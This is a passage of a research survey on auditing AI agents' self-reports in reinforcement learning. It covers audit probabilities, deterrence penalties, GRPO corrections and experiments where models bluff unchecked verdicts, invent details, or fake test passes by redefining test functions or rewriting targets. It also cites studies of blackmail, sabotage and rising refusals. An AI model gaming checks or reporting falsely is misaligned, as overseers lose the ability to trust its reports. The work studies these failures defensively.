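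The result rules out guarantees, but a monitor may still work on some tasks. Someone who knows the digit rules can read an accepted answer and see that it is wrong, but this amounts to a second check because it uses knowledge of the task that the checker lacks. Similarly, a rising pass rate for an agent's claim "The repair works" can't by itself show that more repairs work. Someone has to put at least some of the repairs through a stronger check.

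### Correcting training with partial audits

An audit in this setting shows whether an accepted answer is correct. Training can use audits to make the answers that fail them less likely, but this can also suppress correct answers that resemble the errors. In a simulation, both became less likely at first.

Moya and colleagues therefore remove the part of the correction that would change how fast the acceptance rate is rising. Every accepted answer is either correct or an error, so if the acceptance rate keeps rising at the same speed, any probability that the correction takes from the errors goes to correct answers.

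In the digit task, auditing every accepted answer raised correctness on test questions to 97.2%. Auditing each one with a probability of 25% raised it to 95.2%, only two percentage points less.

The trainer can make a partial audit represent all the answers by dividing each error's contribution to the correction by its audit probability. At 25%, an error that an audit finds counts four times, because on average it stands for three others that nobody audited. This method, called inverse-propensity weighting, makes the average correction equal to that of a full audit. But at an audit probability of 1%, each error found counts 100 times, so a single update can be very noisy and even push the model in the wrong direction. The method also can't account for answers that have no chance of being audited.

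The theory assumes that audits are always right and that the weak check never rejects a correct answer. Real test suites reject some valid repairs, so training could make those repairs rarer even as the correction reduces errors. The guarantee also applies to an idealised form of training, and the evidence from a language model comes from one artificial task.

### Paying for a verdict that nobody checks

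Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, studied a situation closer to an agent's report. A model reads a short Python function and says whether it is correct. If it answers "buggy", it must supply an input on which the function fails, which a program then tests. If it answers "correct", it is rewarded without any check, because tests can't prove that a function has no bugs. Bluffing by calling a buggy function correct always earns the reward, while looking for the bug earns it only if the model finds the bug.

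They predict that honesty will survive if:

**p × r / b > 1**

The ratio is pr/b, where p is the share of the model's counterexamples that work, r is the reward for one that works, and b is the reward for the unchecked verdict, "correct". If 70% of the counterexamples work and r is 1, setting b to 0.8 gives a ratio of 0.875, and the model gets more reward by bluffing. Setting b to 0.5 gives 1.4, and the model gets more reward by being honest.

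They tested this in seven conditions, which also included logic puzzles and school maths. No run with a ratio above 1 ended in bluffing. Six of the seven conditions had a ratio below 1 at which every run ended in bluffing.

When the ratio was just below 1, the outcome depended on whether the model improved quickly enough. In one set of logic puzzles with a ratio of 0.95, honesty fell in all four runs and then recovered because the model got better at producing valid proofs. Bottman and Oblomkov repeated these runs but rewarded honest answers at random, at the same average rate as at the start. All four runs collapsed because this reward gave the model no incentive to improve its proofs.

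Rewards for true claims added to the problem. Half the functions were correct, and rewarding the model for labelling them "correct" made it more likely to give buggy functions the same label. In one run at a ratio of 1.25, a code model recognised only 26% of buggy functions after ten steps. When it trained on buggy functions alone, it recognised 92%, but by step 30 it no longer labelled any correct function "correct". Rewarding bug reports too heavily had a similar effect. At a ratio of 3, two code models labelled only about half of the correct functions "correct". In each case, training made the models more likely to give a particular verdict, even for functions where it was false.

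The bluffing models still represented the difference between the two kinds of puzzle, though they had stopped reporting it. Before reinforcement learning, Bottman and Oblomkov had trained a simple classifier on one model's internal activity, using logic puzzles. In the ten models that later collapsed, the classifier still separated the two kinds with a score of 0.92 to 0.99, where 0.5 is chance.

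In the logic puzzles, either answer can come with a proof, so the grader can reward only proven answers. Runs with that reward stayed at least 90% honest. This method isn't available for the claim "The function is correct" or for most claims that something is absent.

### Two reward models that didn't check facts

A reward model scores answers after training on examples of better and worse ones. Graders often use one when no program can decide whether an answer is right. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen and Llama models against two reward models, one built on Qwen and the other on Llama. The two reward models were equally accurate on a standard test, and neither checked facts. But the Qwen-based one gave higher scores to confident detail, while the Llama-based one gave higher scores to displays of diligence.

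After training, the researchers asked the model 300 questions about studies, laws, novels and other things that don't exist. The honest answer was that it couldn't verify them. They also asked it 300 ordinary factual questions. The results after training are averages of three runs.

| Model | Reward model | Factual questions answered correctly | Factual questions left unanswered | Invented details about nonexistent things |
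|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Before training | 41% | 10% | 83% |
| Qwen | Qwen-based | 35% | 10% | 97% |
| Qwen | Llama-based | 21% | 67% | 17% |
| Llama | Before training | 35% | 21% | 95% |
| Llama | Qwen-based | 30% | 10% | 100% |
| Llama | Llama-based | 2% | 98% | 30% |

The models trained against the Qwen-based reward model invented details almost every time. Those trained against the Llama-based one invented far less, but they stopped answering and typically explained how to look up the answer instead. Both behaviours can appear in an agent's report. The agent might give a precise account of a restore that never happened, or a page of advice on how the user could test the backup.

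Wang and colleagues also tested sycophancy, here meaning the habit of adopting a wrong answer that the user suggests. Neither reward model could detect it, and both gave about the same score to responses that followed a wrong suggestion as to responses that didn't. Training barely changed the habit, which stayed within nine percentage points of its starting level. Wang and colleagues conclude that faults the grader misses will persist, while models learn to produce faults that the grader rewards.

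This seems to conflict with the digit experiment, where errors took over without earning more than correct answers. The difference is probably effort, since a model can give its own answer about as easily as it can repeat the user's, but copying a hint was easier than replacing every digit. An agent's claims usually resemble the digit case. Instead of falsely claiming "The backup can be restored," an agent could spend hours on a restore or admit that it didn't try, but the admission may well score lower.

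These models had fewer than two billion parameters, and a model judge labelled their answers. A person checked 50 of the labels and found one borderline error.

### Effort moves to what the grader measures

Unchecked claims also affect how much work an agent does. Holmström and Milgrom showed in 1991 that people with several tasks shift effort from those that are hard to measure to those that are easy to measure. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply this to AI. In their model, an agent divides a fixed amount of effort among several kinds of quality, and gives each one a weight:

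**weight if measured = λr + (1 − λ)w**

**weight if unmeasured = (1 − λ)w**

Here w is how much the user values that quality and r is the reward for it. The number λ, between 0 and 1, is how much the reward, rather than the user's goals, drives the agent's behaviour.

Suppose an agent has 60 minutes to divide between repairing a program, which tests measure, and verifying the claims in its report, which nobody measures. The user values both equally, so w and r are 1, and quality grows with the square root of the time spent. The best split for the user is 30 minutes each. If λ is 0.5, the agent spends 48 minutes on the repair and 12 on verification. If λ is 0.8, it spends about two minutes on verification.

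Wang and Huang conclude that reward hacking is inevitable whenever the grader leaves something unmeasured and the reward has any influence. But the harm can be small if λ is small. They also acknowledge that work on measured qualities can improve unmeasured ones. For example, an agent that runs the tests to improve its code also gets the evidence for its report.

They expect the problem to grow as agents get more tools, because a grader would have to cover how the tools interact. Going from ten tools to twenty roughly quadruples the number of pairs, from 45 to 190. They suggest testing this by giving the same model more tools and measuring the qualities that the grader ignores, but they didn't run the experiment.

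### Vague, short and irrelevant reports

An agent can also avoid a check by changing what it claims. Suppose a grader checks only claims that are cheap to check, and gives 1 point for a specific claim that passes and takes away 4 for one that fails. If "All 225 tests pass" has a 90% chance of passing, its expected reward is:

**0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 4 = 0.5**

Suppose a grader can't check the claim "I tested the change thoroughly" but gives it 0.6 because it sounds competent. The vague claim then earns more than a specific one the grader can check, even for an agent that ran every test. Raising the penalty for false claims would increase this advantage.

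The closest evidence comes from models trained to write factual answers, with a grader checking individual claims. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), models learned to avoid errors by giving overly brief or uninformative answers.

Rewarding detail as well as accuracy can lead to padding. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) describes a model that added true but general statements that were barely relevant to the question. This improved its scores for accuracy and detail, but its answers won only 36.9% of comparisons with the original model's. When the reward counted accuracy and relevance instead, the model won 54.4%, and its share of correct claims was still 23.1 percentage points higher than the original model's.

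A relevance reward has to be a large enough part of the total reward to discourage irrelevant claims. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) examined a reward in which relevance contributed little, and found that the total rose with the number of true but irrelevant claims. For every method that gave long answers, about two-fifths of those answers contained such claims.

None of these experiments involved agents reporting on their own work, but the same incentives apply to such reports. An agent could truthfully list a dozen files it opened and never mention whether the backup restores. A grader that checks only the report's sentences would miss the omission, as with the skipped files in OverclaimBench. To remove the incentive, the grader would have to score "I did not test the restore" above silence or a vague assurance.

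### Does honesty spread to unchecked claims?

In Wang and Huang's formula, an agent puts effort into unmeasured work only because of the weight it gives to the user's goals. Checking the claims that are easy to check might increase that weight. A model that learns to report its test runs truthfully might then also report truthfully on backups, even if nobody ever restores one during training to check.

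*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) distinguishes truthfulness, which is saying what is true, from honesty, which is saying what one believes. Developers can reward true answers wherever they can check them, but this doesn't guarantee that the agent will be honest elsewhere. An agent that is always honest could earn the same reward throughout training as one that is honest only about checkable claims. Only experiments can show which of the two a given kind of training tends to produce.

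In the most encouraging experiment, *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI replaced 5% of a model's usual reinforcement learning with conversations that rewarded truthfulness, caution and other good traits. In one example, the user asks about a medical study the model cited earlier. To answer well, the model has to admit that it can't verify the study and retract the claim.

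On 44 of 53 evaluations, the new model did better than a model that had the same amount of ordinary training. One of these evaluations measured deceptive tool use, although the added conversations didn't train tool use. In another run, all the added conversations were about health, yet the model improved on 17 of 19 evaluations outside health. Its score for avoiding reward hacking in code rose from 0.14 to 0.40. The same conversations with a reward for general helpfulness produced no significant improvement, so the gains came from what the reward favoured.

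Refusals also rose with the new model, from 13.2% to 23.9% across the alignment evaluations and by 16 percentage points on deceptive tool use. But when Jagadeesh and colleagues compared only cases in which neither model refused, the new model still scored higher on 19 of 20 evaluations, including the one for deceptive tool use. They conclude that the extra refusals don't explain the improvement.

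This is evidence that good behaviour can spread to new situations, but it doesn't directly test whether honesty spreads from claims that are easy to check to claims that are hard to check. The reward used written criteria for each conversation and covered fifteen traits, so it was much broader than checking whether an agent ran the tests. A direct test would reward accuracy only on the easily checked claims, then thoroughly check the same agent's other claims without using the results in the reward.

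Anthropic's results suggest that narrow training may not generalise far. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to stop a model from blackmailing people or sabotaging research in fictional dilemmas. Training on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the model behaved well reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the example responses also explained the ethical reasons, misbehaviour fell to about 3%. But training on dilemmas like those in the test didn't reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits.

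Another dataset, in which users faced ethical dilemmas and the model gave them careful advice, worked better. It matched the best results on the test with 3 million tokens, compared with 85 million for the similar dilemmas, and it also improved behaviour in the audits. Kutasov and colleagues think that teaching the reasons for good behaviour helps it carry over to new situations. Their experiments concerned blackmail and sabotage, not false reports, but a model trained only on claims about test runs could likewise pass an honesty test made of such claims without becoming more honest about anything else.

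What a model learns from an example also depends on its earlier training. In another experiment, Anthropic trained two models on different descriptions of their values, then on identical examples of cheese preferences. Each model then applied the values from its description to new subjects, including art and transport. The same checks on claims that are easy to check might therefore make one model honest in general and another honest only about test runs.

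Learning one bad behavior can also lead to others. Jagadeesh and colleagues cite an experiment in which models learned to exploit their reward and, at about the same point in training, began trying to sabotage safety work. Kutasov and colleagues don't believe their methods would keep a model from learning to reward hack in environments that encourage it. An agent could therefore be trained for honesty in some conversations and still be rewarded for false claims about backups in others.

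## How to divide a checking budget among claim types

Few training runs have the budget to check every claim thoroughly, so the builders have to choose which claims get the expensive checks. They may want to estimate accurately the reward each rollout deserves, or to make sure that an agent doesn't gain by making false claims. The right audit probabilities for accurate estimates depend heavily on the cost of each check, while those for deterrence depend on how much reward a false claim earns if nobody checks it and how much it loses if somebody does.

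### When a false claim stops paying

Suppose a false claim earns g points if nobody audits it and loses F points if an audit exposes it. Admitting that the work wasn't done earns zero. If p is the audit probability, the false claim earns (1 − p)g − pF on average, which is negative when:

**p > g / (g + F)**

The builders have to audit more than half of the claims if the penalty equals the gain, but just over 10% if the penalty is nine times the gain. The formula doesn't include the price of an audit, so claims with the same gain and penalty need the same audit probability whether a check costs a cent or a hundred dollars.

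*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) derives an equivalent condition for a language model whose answers a second model may audit. In the paper, the first model has an "incentive" to do something if training makes that behaviour more likely, even if the model never thinks about its chances of being caught.

Deterring one type of false claim isn't enough if the agent can switch to another. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) models benefit applicants who may misstate their assets, and assumes that everyone who lies picks the false report with the highest expected profit. Suppose an agent gains one point for a false claim that isn't audited and loses nine points for one that is. If a grader audits 20% of claims about tests but only 5% of claims about restoring backups, a false test claim loses one point on average and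 a false restore claim gains half a point, so training would favour false claims about restores.

### Rare audits with heavy penalties

Under the formula, a heavier penalty can also make up for fewer audits. Becker (1974, first published in 1968) works out this trade-off for criminal law in *Crime and Punishment*. He assumes that people commit an offence if they expect to gain more from it than from other uses of their time. If they care only about the average outcome, halving the chance of conviction and doubling the fine leaves deterrence unchanged and saves money on police and courts. The cheapest policy is then to convict almost no one and impose enormous fines on those who are convicted.

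This also works for people who dislike risk, since a rare, huge fine is a bigger gamble than a frequent small one. It fails for people who like risk. Becker thought real offenders liked risk, because the evidence suggested they responded more to the chance of conviction than to the size of the punishment.

Fines also have a ceiling. Polinsky and Shavell (2005), in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, point out that nobody can pay more than they own, so even the largest possible fine may deter too little. Some training methods impose a similar ceiling on penalties. In its original form, GRPO subtracts the group average from each score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If seven of eight rollouts score the same and the eighth gets a penalty, its adjusted score is about −2.5, regardless of the penalty's size.

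Rare audits also leave most updates without a penalty. At an audit probability of 1%, about 92% of groups of eight contain no audited rollout, so false claims keep their full reward in those groups. Becker's argument depends on the average over all groups, and a model may learn a lot from the unaudited groups before a penalty arrives. Wang and colleagues found that frequent mild audits worked better than rare severe ones in an experiment that the next section describes.

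Polinsky and Shavell's survey also covers marginal deterrence, the problem of discouraging a worse offence once someone has decided to commit a lesser one. If a single false claim brings a rollout the maximum penalty, the agent loses nothing by adding a second. Penalizing each false claim separately avoids this.

### What an unverified report can earn

Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, considers reports that nobody verifies. In one version of his model, an investor finances a firm, and only the firm knows how much the project earned. Verification always reveals the true figure but costs money. The two agree in advance which results to verify and what the firm will pay in each case.

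Townsend proves that the firm must pay the same amount for every unverified result, because otherwise it would always report whichever one required the lowest payment. Under further assumptions, the best contract looks like ordinary debt, where the firm either pays a fixed sum or declares that it earned too little and submits to verification.

The same logic applies to an agent's report. If nobody checks claims that a backup can be restored, "The backup can be restored" must get the same reward as "I did not test the restore". Otherwise training favours whichever sentence gets more reward, whether or not it is true. Bottman and Oblomkov's models behaved this way when the reward for the unchecked verdict "correct" was too high.

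Townsend's main results cover only contracts in which the investor either always or never verifies a given report. He then gives an example with two possible outcomes, in which random verification does better. If the investor verifies every report of a low outcome, a firm that lies is certain to lose. A smaller chance of being caught would still keep the firm honest, so the investor can skip some of the checks and save their cost.

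In 1989, the economists Dilip Mookherjee and Ivan Png extended this to taxes and insurance. They assumed that an authority can observe a person's income at a cost, and showed that in very general circumstances it should audit some reports at random and reward people whose reports turn out to be true. In training, this would mean a bonus for claims that pass an audit. The bonus gives an agent more reason to do the work and report it truthfully, but it doesn't change the threshold above, which comes from comparing a false claim with an honest admission.

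These schemes work only if the auditor keeps auditing after people become honest. Agarwal and colleagues show how this can fail when the auditor is a model that also learns from rewards. Suppose it gains one point for each bad answer it catches, loses 0.1 points for each audit, and has no penalty for false alarms. Auditing then increases its expected reward only while more than 10% of the answers are bad. Once the share falls below 10%, the auditor learns to stop, and bad answers start to earn reward again. Agarwal and colleagues respond by adjusting both models' rewards during training. A simpler remedy is to fix the audit probability in advance and choose the rollouts at random, after the agent has written its report.

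### Where an audit improves the estimate most

For estimation, an audit is worth more if the cheap check's verdict is unreliable. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, combine a weak check on every item with a strong check on some. The estimated reward for an audited claim is:

**weak score + (strong score − weak score) / p**

An unaudited claim keeps its weak score. This method is the inverse-propensity weighting that Moya and colleagues used, so the estimate is right on average but noisy when the audit probability is low.

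Suppose there are N claims of one type, each audit costs c dollars, and s is the standard deviation of the correction, meaning the strong score minus the weak score. If the average correction for each type comes from that type's own audits, then auditing a share p has these effects:

**added variance = N × s² × (1/p − 1)**

**cost = N × c × p**

Raising p slightly reduces the variance by s²/(cp²) per dollar. If this figure is higher for one type than for another, moving a dollar to that type improves the estimate. The best division therefore makes it equal for all types, which gives:

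**p = k × s / √c, but never more than 1**

The number k is the same for every type, and the builders set it so that the total cost equals the budget. Quadrupling the price of a check halves the audit probability, and doubling s doubles it. This rule is a version of Neyman allocation, named after the statistician Jerzy Neyman, that includes costs. Angelopoulos and colleagues derive a closely related rule that uses the typical size of the weak check's error in place of s.

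This example has 1,000 claims of each of four types and a budget of $1,000. At illustrative prices, a log lookup is free, a judge's verdict costs 12 cents, a full test run costs $2 and a restore test costs $20. Checking every claim would cost $22,120. The weak check has accepted every claim, and s is the same for all four types. So k × s is 1/(√0.12 + √2 + √20), or about 0.16, and dividing it by the square root of each price gives the audit probabilities below.

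| Check | Price | Audit probability | Number of checks | Spending | Penalty needed for deterrence, as a multiple of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log lookup | Free | 100% | 1,000 | $0 | None |
| Judge verdict | $0.12 | 46% | 463 | $56 | 1.2 |
| Full test run | $2 | 11% | 113 | $227 | 7.8 |
| Restore test | $20 | 3.6% | 36 | $718 | 27 |

Restore tests get the lowest audit probability but take almost three quarters of the money. If 10% of the claims of each type are false, there are 400 false claims, and this division estimates that number with a standard error of about 57. Auditing the three priced types at the same rate, 4.5%, would raise the standard error to about 76. But the equal rate is better for deterrence, because a penalty just over 21 times the gain from a false claim would then deter false claims of every type.

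The correction that makes the reward estimate unbiased is also the break-even penalty for deterrence. Suppose a false restore claim earns one point when nobody audits it. At an audit probability of 3.6%, the formula for the estimated reward gives an exposed claim 1 − 1/0.036, or about −27 points, which matches the 27 in the table. On average, a false claim then earns its true value of zero, and the builders have to add a further penalty to make it lose points.

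The example fixes the number of claims, but builders can often choose how many rollouts to collect. Angelopoulos and colleagues give a rule for this case too. Suppose a 12-cent judge is wrong about 5% of restore claims, half the claims are true and a restore test costs $20. The best single audit probability is then:

**√((0.12 / 20) × 0.05 / (0.25 − 0.05)) ≈ 3.9%**

The 0.25 is the variance of the true scores. A larger budget would pay for more claims at the same rate. If the judge's errors were nearly as large as that variance, its verdicts would be worthless, and it would be best to run the strong check on every claim collected.

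### Harm, rare falsehoods and faulty checks

The next table changes one assumption at a time and keeps the budget at $1,000. Log lookups stay at 100% throughout. Unless a row shows a different rate, 10% of the claims of each type are false.

| Assumption | Judge verdicts | Test runs | Restore tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 46% | 11% | 3.6% |
| A false restore claim does ten times the harm | 6% | 1.5% | 4.8% |
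| Only 1% of restore claims are false | 89% | 22% | 2.3% |
| Test runs give the wrong result 10% of the time | 41% | 16% | 3.2% |

A false claim about a backup can make a company lose its data, which is usually far worse than a wrong count of emails. To account for harm, the builders can multiply each correction by the harm the error would do, which multiplies s by the same number. Making restore errors ten times as important barely raises their audit probability, because $1,000 pays for at most 50 restore tests, or 5% of the claims. Even that small increase leaves less money for checking other claims, so a false claim about the tests would now need a penalty of about 65 times the gain. Greater harm is therefore a better reason to enlarge the budget than to divide it differently.

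If only 1% of restore claims are false, s falls from 0.3 to 0.1 and more of the budget goes to the other types. But the builders don't know this rate in advance. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) notes that nobody can apply the ideal allocation directly, because it depends on the audit results. The usual remedy is to estimate s from a pilot, a small first round of audits. According to *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026), estimates from a small pilot can be so noisy that the resulting allocation is worse than an equal split.

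Rare false claims make this worse. With 23 restore tests and a 1% false rate, there is a 79% chance of finding no false claims. The estimated s would then be zero, and the rule would stop the restore tests. But 23 clean results are compatible with a false rate of up to about 13%, by the same arithmetic as in the crash example, known as the rule of three. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026), a study of auditing labels produced by a language model, spends 30% of its audits on a pilot and uses the rule of three to set a minimum for the rest. A minimum is also useful in training because the audits themselves may be keeping false claims rare, and those claims may return if the audits stop.

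Faulty checks weaken deterrence. If a restore test catches only 80% of false claims, an audit probability of 3.6% deters only as well as one of 2.9% with a perfect test, and the penalty has to be 34 times the gain instead of 27. Heavy penalties also make false alarms more damaging. If the same test wrongly rejects 5% of true claims, a true claim loses only about 6% of its reward on average, but the loss falls entirely on the few rollouts that are audited and wrongly rejected. Each of these scores about 35 points lower for a claim worth one point.

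For estimation, random errors are easier to handle if the builders know how often they occur. Wang (2026), in *Decision-Observable Reinforcement Learning*, gives a correction for a check that reverses the true result with probability e:

**corrected result = (result − e) / (1 − 2e)**

If e is 10%, a pass counts as 1.125 and a fail as −0.125. The average is right again, but each result is noisier, so the rule calls for more test runs to average that out. This correction works if the test gives wrong results at random, but not if it never runs the broken function, because then the same false claims pass every time.

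### Always, sometimes or no credit

For each type of claim, the builders can check every instance, audit a sample or give no credit.

They should check every instance when the check costs little compared with the rollout. Log lookups clearly qualify, and other checks would too with a larger budget. At $5,000, for example, the rule sets check rates of 100% for judge verdicts, 59% for test runs and 19% for restore tests. Polinsky's *Optimal Fines and Auditing When Wealth is Costly to Observe* finds the same pattern when an authority audits what offenders say about their wealth. The best audit probability rises as audits get cheaper, and reaches 100% if they are cheap enough.

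Sampling is suitable if the affordable audit probability and the largest workable penalty are enough to deter false claims. If they aren't, the builders can reduce the credit. Rearranging the threshold gives the most that a claim can safely earn:

**g < F × p / (1 − p)**

If penalties above 10 points make training unstable, judge and test claims can still earn a full point at the audit probabilities in the original example, but a restore claim has to earn less than 0.37 points. The limit is zero for claims that are never audited, which agrees with Townsend's result. Brzustowski and Erlanson (2024), in *Optimal Allowance with Limited Auditing Capacity*, reach a related conclusion about people who ask for shares of a good when only a fixed number of audits is available. The best policy draws its random audits only from people who report a need above a cutoff. Training could similarly audit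 only claims that earn more than a small amount.

Giving no credit to restore claims would also free $718 for other checks. The same $1,000 would then pay for a judge's verdict on every claim that needs one and a test run for 44% of the test claims. A penalty of 1.3 times the gain would then deter false claims about the tests.

The builders also have to make sure that a claim with no official credit really gets no reward. A reward model that gives confident reports higher scores may still score "The backup can be restored" above an honest admission. One way to check is to score the same report with each sentence, and any difference between the two scores is the g in the threshold.

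Even a good policy will probably leave some false claims. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) analyses a single audit rate for people who differ in how much they lose when caught. Deterring everyone is the best policy only when audits are free, because deterring the last few people takes so many audits. Claims in training vary similarly. If a false restore claim rescues an otherwise failed rollout and earns two points instead of one, a 27-point penalty deters it only if the chance of an audit is above 6.9%. Running restore tests at that rate would cost $1,380, more than the whole budget.

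Withholding credit has a drawback too. It removes the reward for falsely claiming that a backup was restored, but an agent that earns nothing for a true restore claim has no reason to test the backup, unless the reward depends on the restore in some other way.

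## Experiments on sampling costly checks during training

The audit probabilities in the previous section come from averages over many claims. Training updates the model slightly after every batch, and the effect of one audit depends on how the training method turns scores into updates.

The experiments use GRPO (group relative policy optimization) or a close variant. GRPO samples several attempts at the same prompt, often 8 or 16, and computes each attempt's advantage by subtracting the group's average score from its own and usually dividing by the standard deviation. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If every attempt in the group earns the same score, even a high one, the advantages are all zero and the scores have no effect on training.

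### Cancelling a push or reversing it

In *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied how to allocate a limited number of strong checks in GRPO. Their weak check gives a score of *a* to attempts it accepts and *b* to attempts it rejects. The strong check examines only accepted attempts. When it catches a false pass, they change the score to 2*b* − *a*, which is as far below *b* as *a* is above it. The obvious choice would have been *b*, the score of any other failure.

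In one of the two tasks, a is 3.5 and b is 0.5, so a caught false pass scores −2.5. Suppose a group of 16 attempts contains 4 false passes and 12 ordinary failures. The table omits the division by the standard deviation, which doesn't change any signs.

| Score of the false passes | Group average | Advantage of a false pass | Advantage of an ordinary failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 (no audit) | 1.25 | +2.25 | −0.75 |
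| 0.5 (b) | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| −2.5 (2b − a) | −0.25 | −2.25 | +0.75 |

If caught false passes score b, all 16 attempts have the same score and the model learns nothing from the group. The audit stops training from reinforcing false passes in this group, but training still reinforces those in unaudited groups at full strength. If caught false passes score 2b − a instead, training on the audited group discourages them as strongly as it would have reinforced them without the audit.

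The choice matters less when the group also contains correct solutions. If 2 of the 12 failures had been correct, a score of b would already put the false passes 0.375 points below average. The lower score is most useful on problems the model can't solve yet, where every pass is false.

### Fewest passes first

Li and colleagues choose what to audit in each batch as follows:

1. Run the weak check on every attempt and count the passes in each group.
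2. Sort the groups that have at least one pass, from fewest passes to most.
3. Run the strong check on every pass in the first group, then in the next, until the budget runs out. The budget is a fixed share of all passes in the batch.
4. If the next group has more passes than the remaining budget covers, audit it with a probability that keeps the average cost on budget.

Suppose four groups have 2, 5, 9 and 14 passes, and the budget is 10 checks, a third of the 30 passes. The trainer checks the groups with 2 and 5 passes, which leaves 3 checks for the group with 9, so it audits that group a third of the time.

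This order arises because a false pass gains more when fewer other attempts pass. In the example above, each of the 4 false passes was 2.25 points above average. In a group with 12 false passes and 4 failures, each false pass is only 0.75 points above average. The false passes total 9 points above average in both groups, but reversing that push takes 4 checks in the first group and 12 in the second.

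Passes in low-pass groups seem unlikely to be mostly genuine, since a lone pass is suspicious when the other 15 attempts at the problem failed. If they were mostly genuine, checking these groups first would be a bad choice. In the first five training steps, 55% to 63% of the passes that Li and colleagues checked in this order were false, compared with 44% to 46% when they checked groups in random order.

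### Results on programming problems

In the first task, a model with 4 billion parameters solved programming problems. An answer could fool the weak check by defining its own function for running tests, which the grader would then use. The strong check ran the problem's real tests. Every run lasted 40 steps and started from a model that already produced false passes in about a quarter of its attempts. Ranges in the table cover three runs.

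| Passes that got the strong check | Score of a caught false pass | False passes in the last ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 53% |
| A third, picked one by one at random | −2.5 | 46–56% |
| A third, whole groups in random order | −2.5 | 36–52% |
| A third, fewest passes first | −2.5 | 0–0.2% |
| All | 0.5 | 1–21% |
| All | −2.5 | 0% |

Checking the groups with the fewest passes first took 1,314 to 1,385 strong checks per run, about half as many as checking random groups. Both methods had a budget equal to the same share of passes, so the number of checks fell as false passes disappeared.

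Checking every pass and scoring false passes as ordinary failures was less reliable than checking a third of passes and scoring the false ones lower than ordinary failures. One cause is that a correct solution can also define its own test function. In the worst of the runs that checked every pass, such solutions made up 16% of attempts near the end, and rewarding them reinforced the habit. An agent's claims could have the same problem. If an agent writes "The tests pass" without running the tests, and they do pass, a grader that checks only whether the claim is true will reward the agent for skipping them.

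The model solved about as many problems with fewest-first audits as with random group audits, both during training and on new problems, so removing the false passes didn't make it better at programming. But it did let someone trust a pass, because at most 0.3% of attempts on the new problems were false passes after fewest-first audits, compared with 49% to 62% after random group audits.

The second task was Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle. A 3-billion-parameter model had to combine given numbers to reach a target, and it wrote both its expression and the target into a file. It could pass the weak check by changing the target to match its expression's result. Random group audits failed here too, though they were tested in only one run. That run ended with 50% false passes, compared with 0.1% for fewest passes first. This time test accuracy was also lower, by 5.3 percentage points.

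### Why a third was too few at random

The previous section's deterrence threshold predicts that random audits would fail here. A score of 2b − a makes the penalty equal to the gain, so audits have to catch more than half of the false passes. With a third of groups audited at random, two groups reinforce false passes for every one that discourages them, which leaves about a third of the original reinforcement. The threshold is somewhat lower if the groups contain correct solutions, but it is still 42% in the example with two correct solutions. Checking low-pass groups first avoids this problem because each check there reverses the most reinforcement.

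Fewest-first audits also need a large enough budget. On the programming task, a budget of 10% of passes left false passes at 40% and 45% in two runs, while a budget of 20% left them below 0.3%.

When Li and colleagues raised the penalty to −11.5 at a budget of 10%, as Becker's theory would suggest, false passes fell to 2% by the middle of the run but rose to 10% by the end. They reached 45% within ten steps when training continued. The division by the standard deviation explains much of this, because −11.5 produces practically the same advantages as −2.5 in a group where every pass is false and the trainer audits all of them. At a budget of a third, a penalty of −0.25 was also enough in a single run, because it is still below the 0.5 points for an ordinary failure.

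At the 10% budget, the correction worked when it was made larger after the division. Multiplying the change in the advantages by 3.1 cut false passes to 0.04%, with a third as many checks as the 33% budget used. This result also comes from a single run.

Starting audits early may also matter. In a pilot that began 40 steps later, when false passes had probably spread further, fewest-first audits with a 20% budget still left 31% false passes at the end.

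### Unbiased corrections and noise

A trainer can audit at random, rather than selecting which groups to audit, and keep the reward correct on average with inverse-propensity weighting, which divides each correction by the probability of an audit. In Countdown, with 28% of passes audited, this weighting gives a caught false pass a score of about −5.9 instead of −0.8.

Li and colleagues compared this with fewest-first audits, using about the same number of strong checks. It deterred false passes, which fell below 1% in all three runs. But the models' solve rate on test problems was 6.1 to 11.8 percentage points lower than that of models trained with fewest-first audits.

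They also tested a correction from a blog post by Sakib, Ahmed and Rahman, *Audit the group, not the patch* (October 2026). According to Li and colleagues, the post is about coding agents whose patches would ideally face a full test suite, and it measures how accurately random audits estimate the resulting training signal, without training a model. Its correction applies to whole groups, after GRPO has computed the advantages. In the example with 4 false passes, auditing the group moves each one's advantage from +2.25 to −2.25, a change of −4.5. If the trainer audits a third of groups, it multiplies this change by three:

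**audited group: 2.25 − 3 × 4.5 = −11.25**

**unaudited group: +2.25**

The average of one group at −11.25 and two at +2.25 is −2.25, the value a full audit would give, but no single update contains that average. In Countdown, this correction cut false passes to between 0.4% and 2.2%, but the share of test problems the models solved was 8.0 to 11.5 points lower than with fewest-first audits.

Li and colleagues conclude that the loss in accuracy comes from the randomness of the estimates and the way the method distributes its audits, though they couldn't tell which part of the randomness is responsible. They ruled out a flaw in the full audit that both corrections approximate, because auditing every pass gave accuracy within about two points of fewest-first audits, which used 28% as many checks. When they audited low-pass groups more often and adjusted the group correction to match, accuracy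 came within 1.2 points of fewest-first audits in the one run they tried, but setting those audit probabilities took 5,250 strong checks outside the run's budget.

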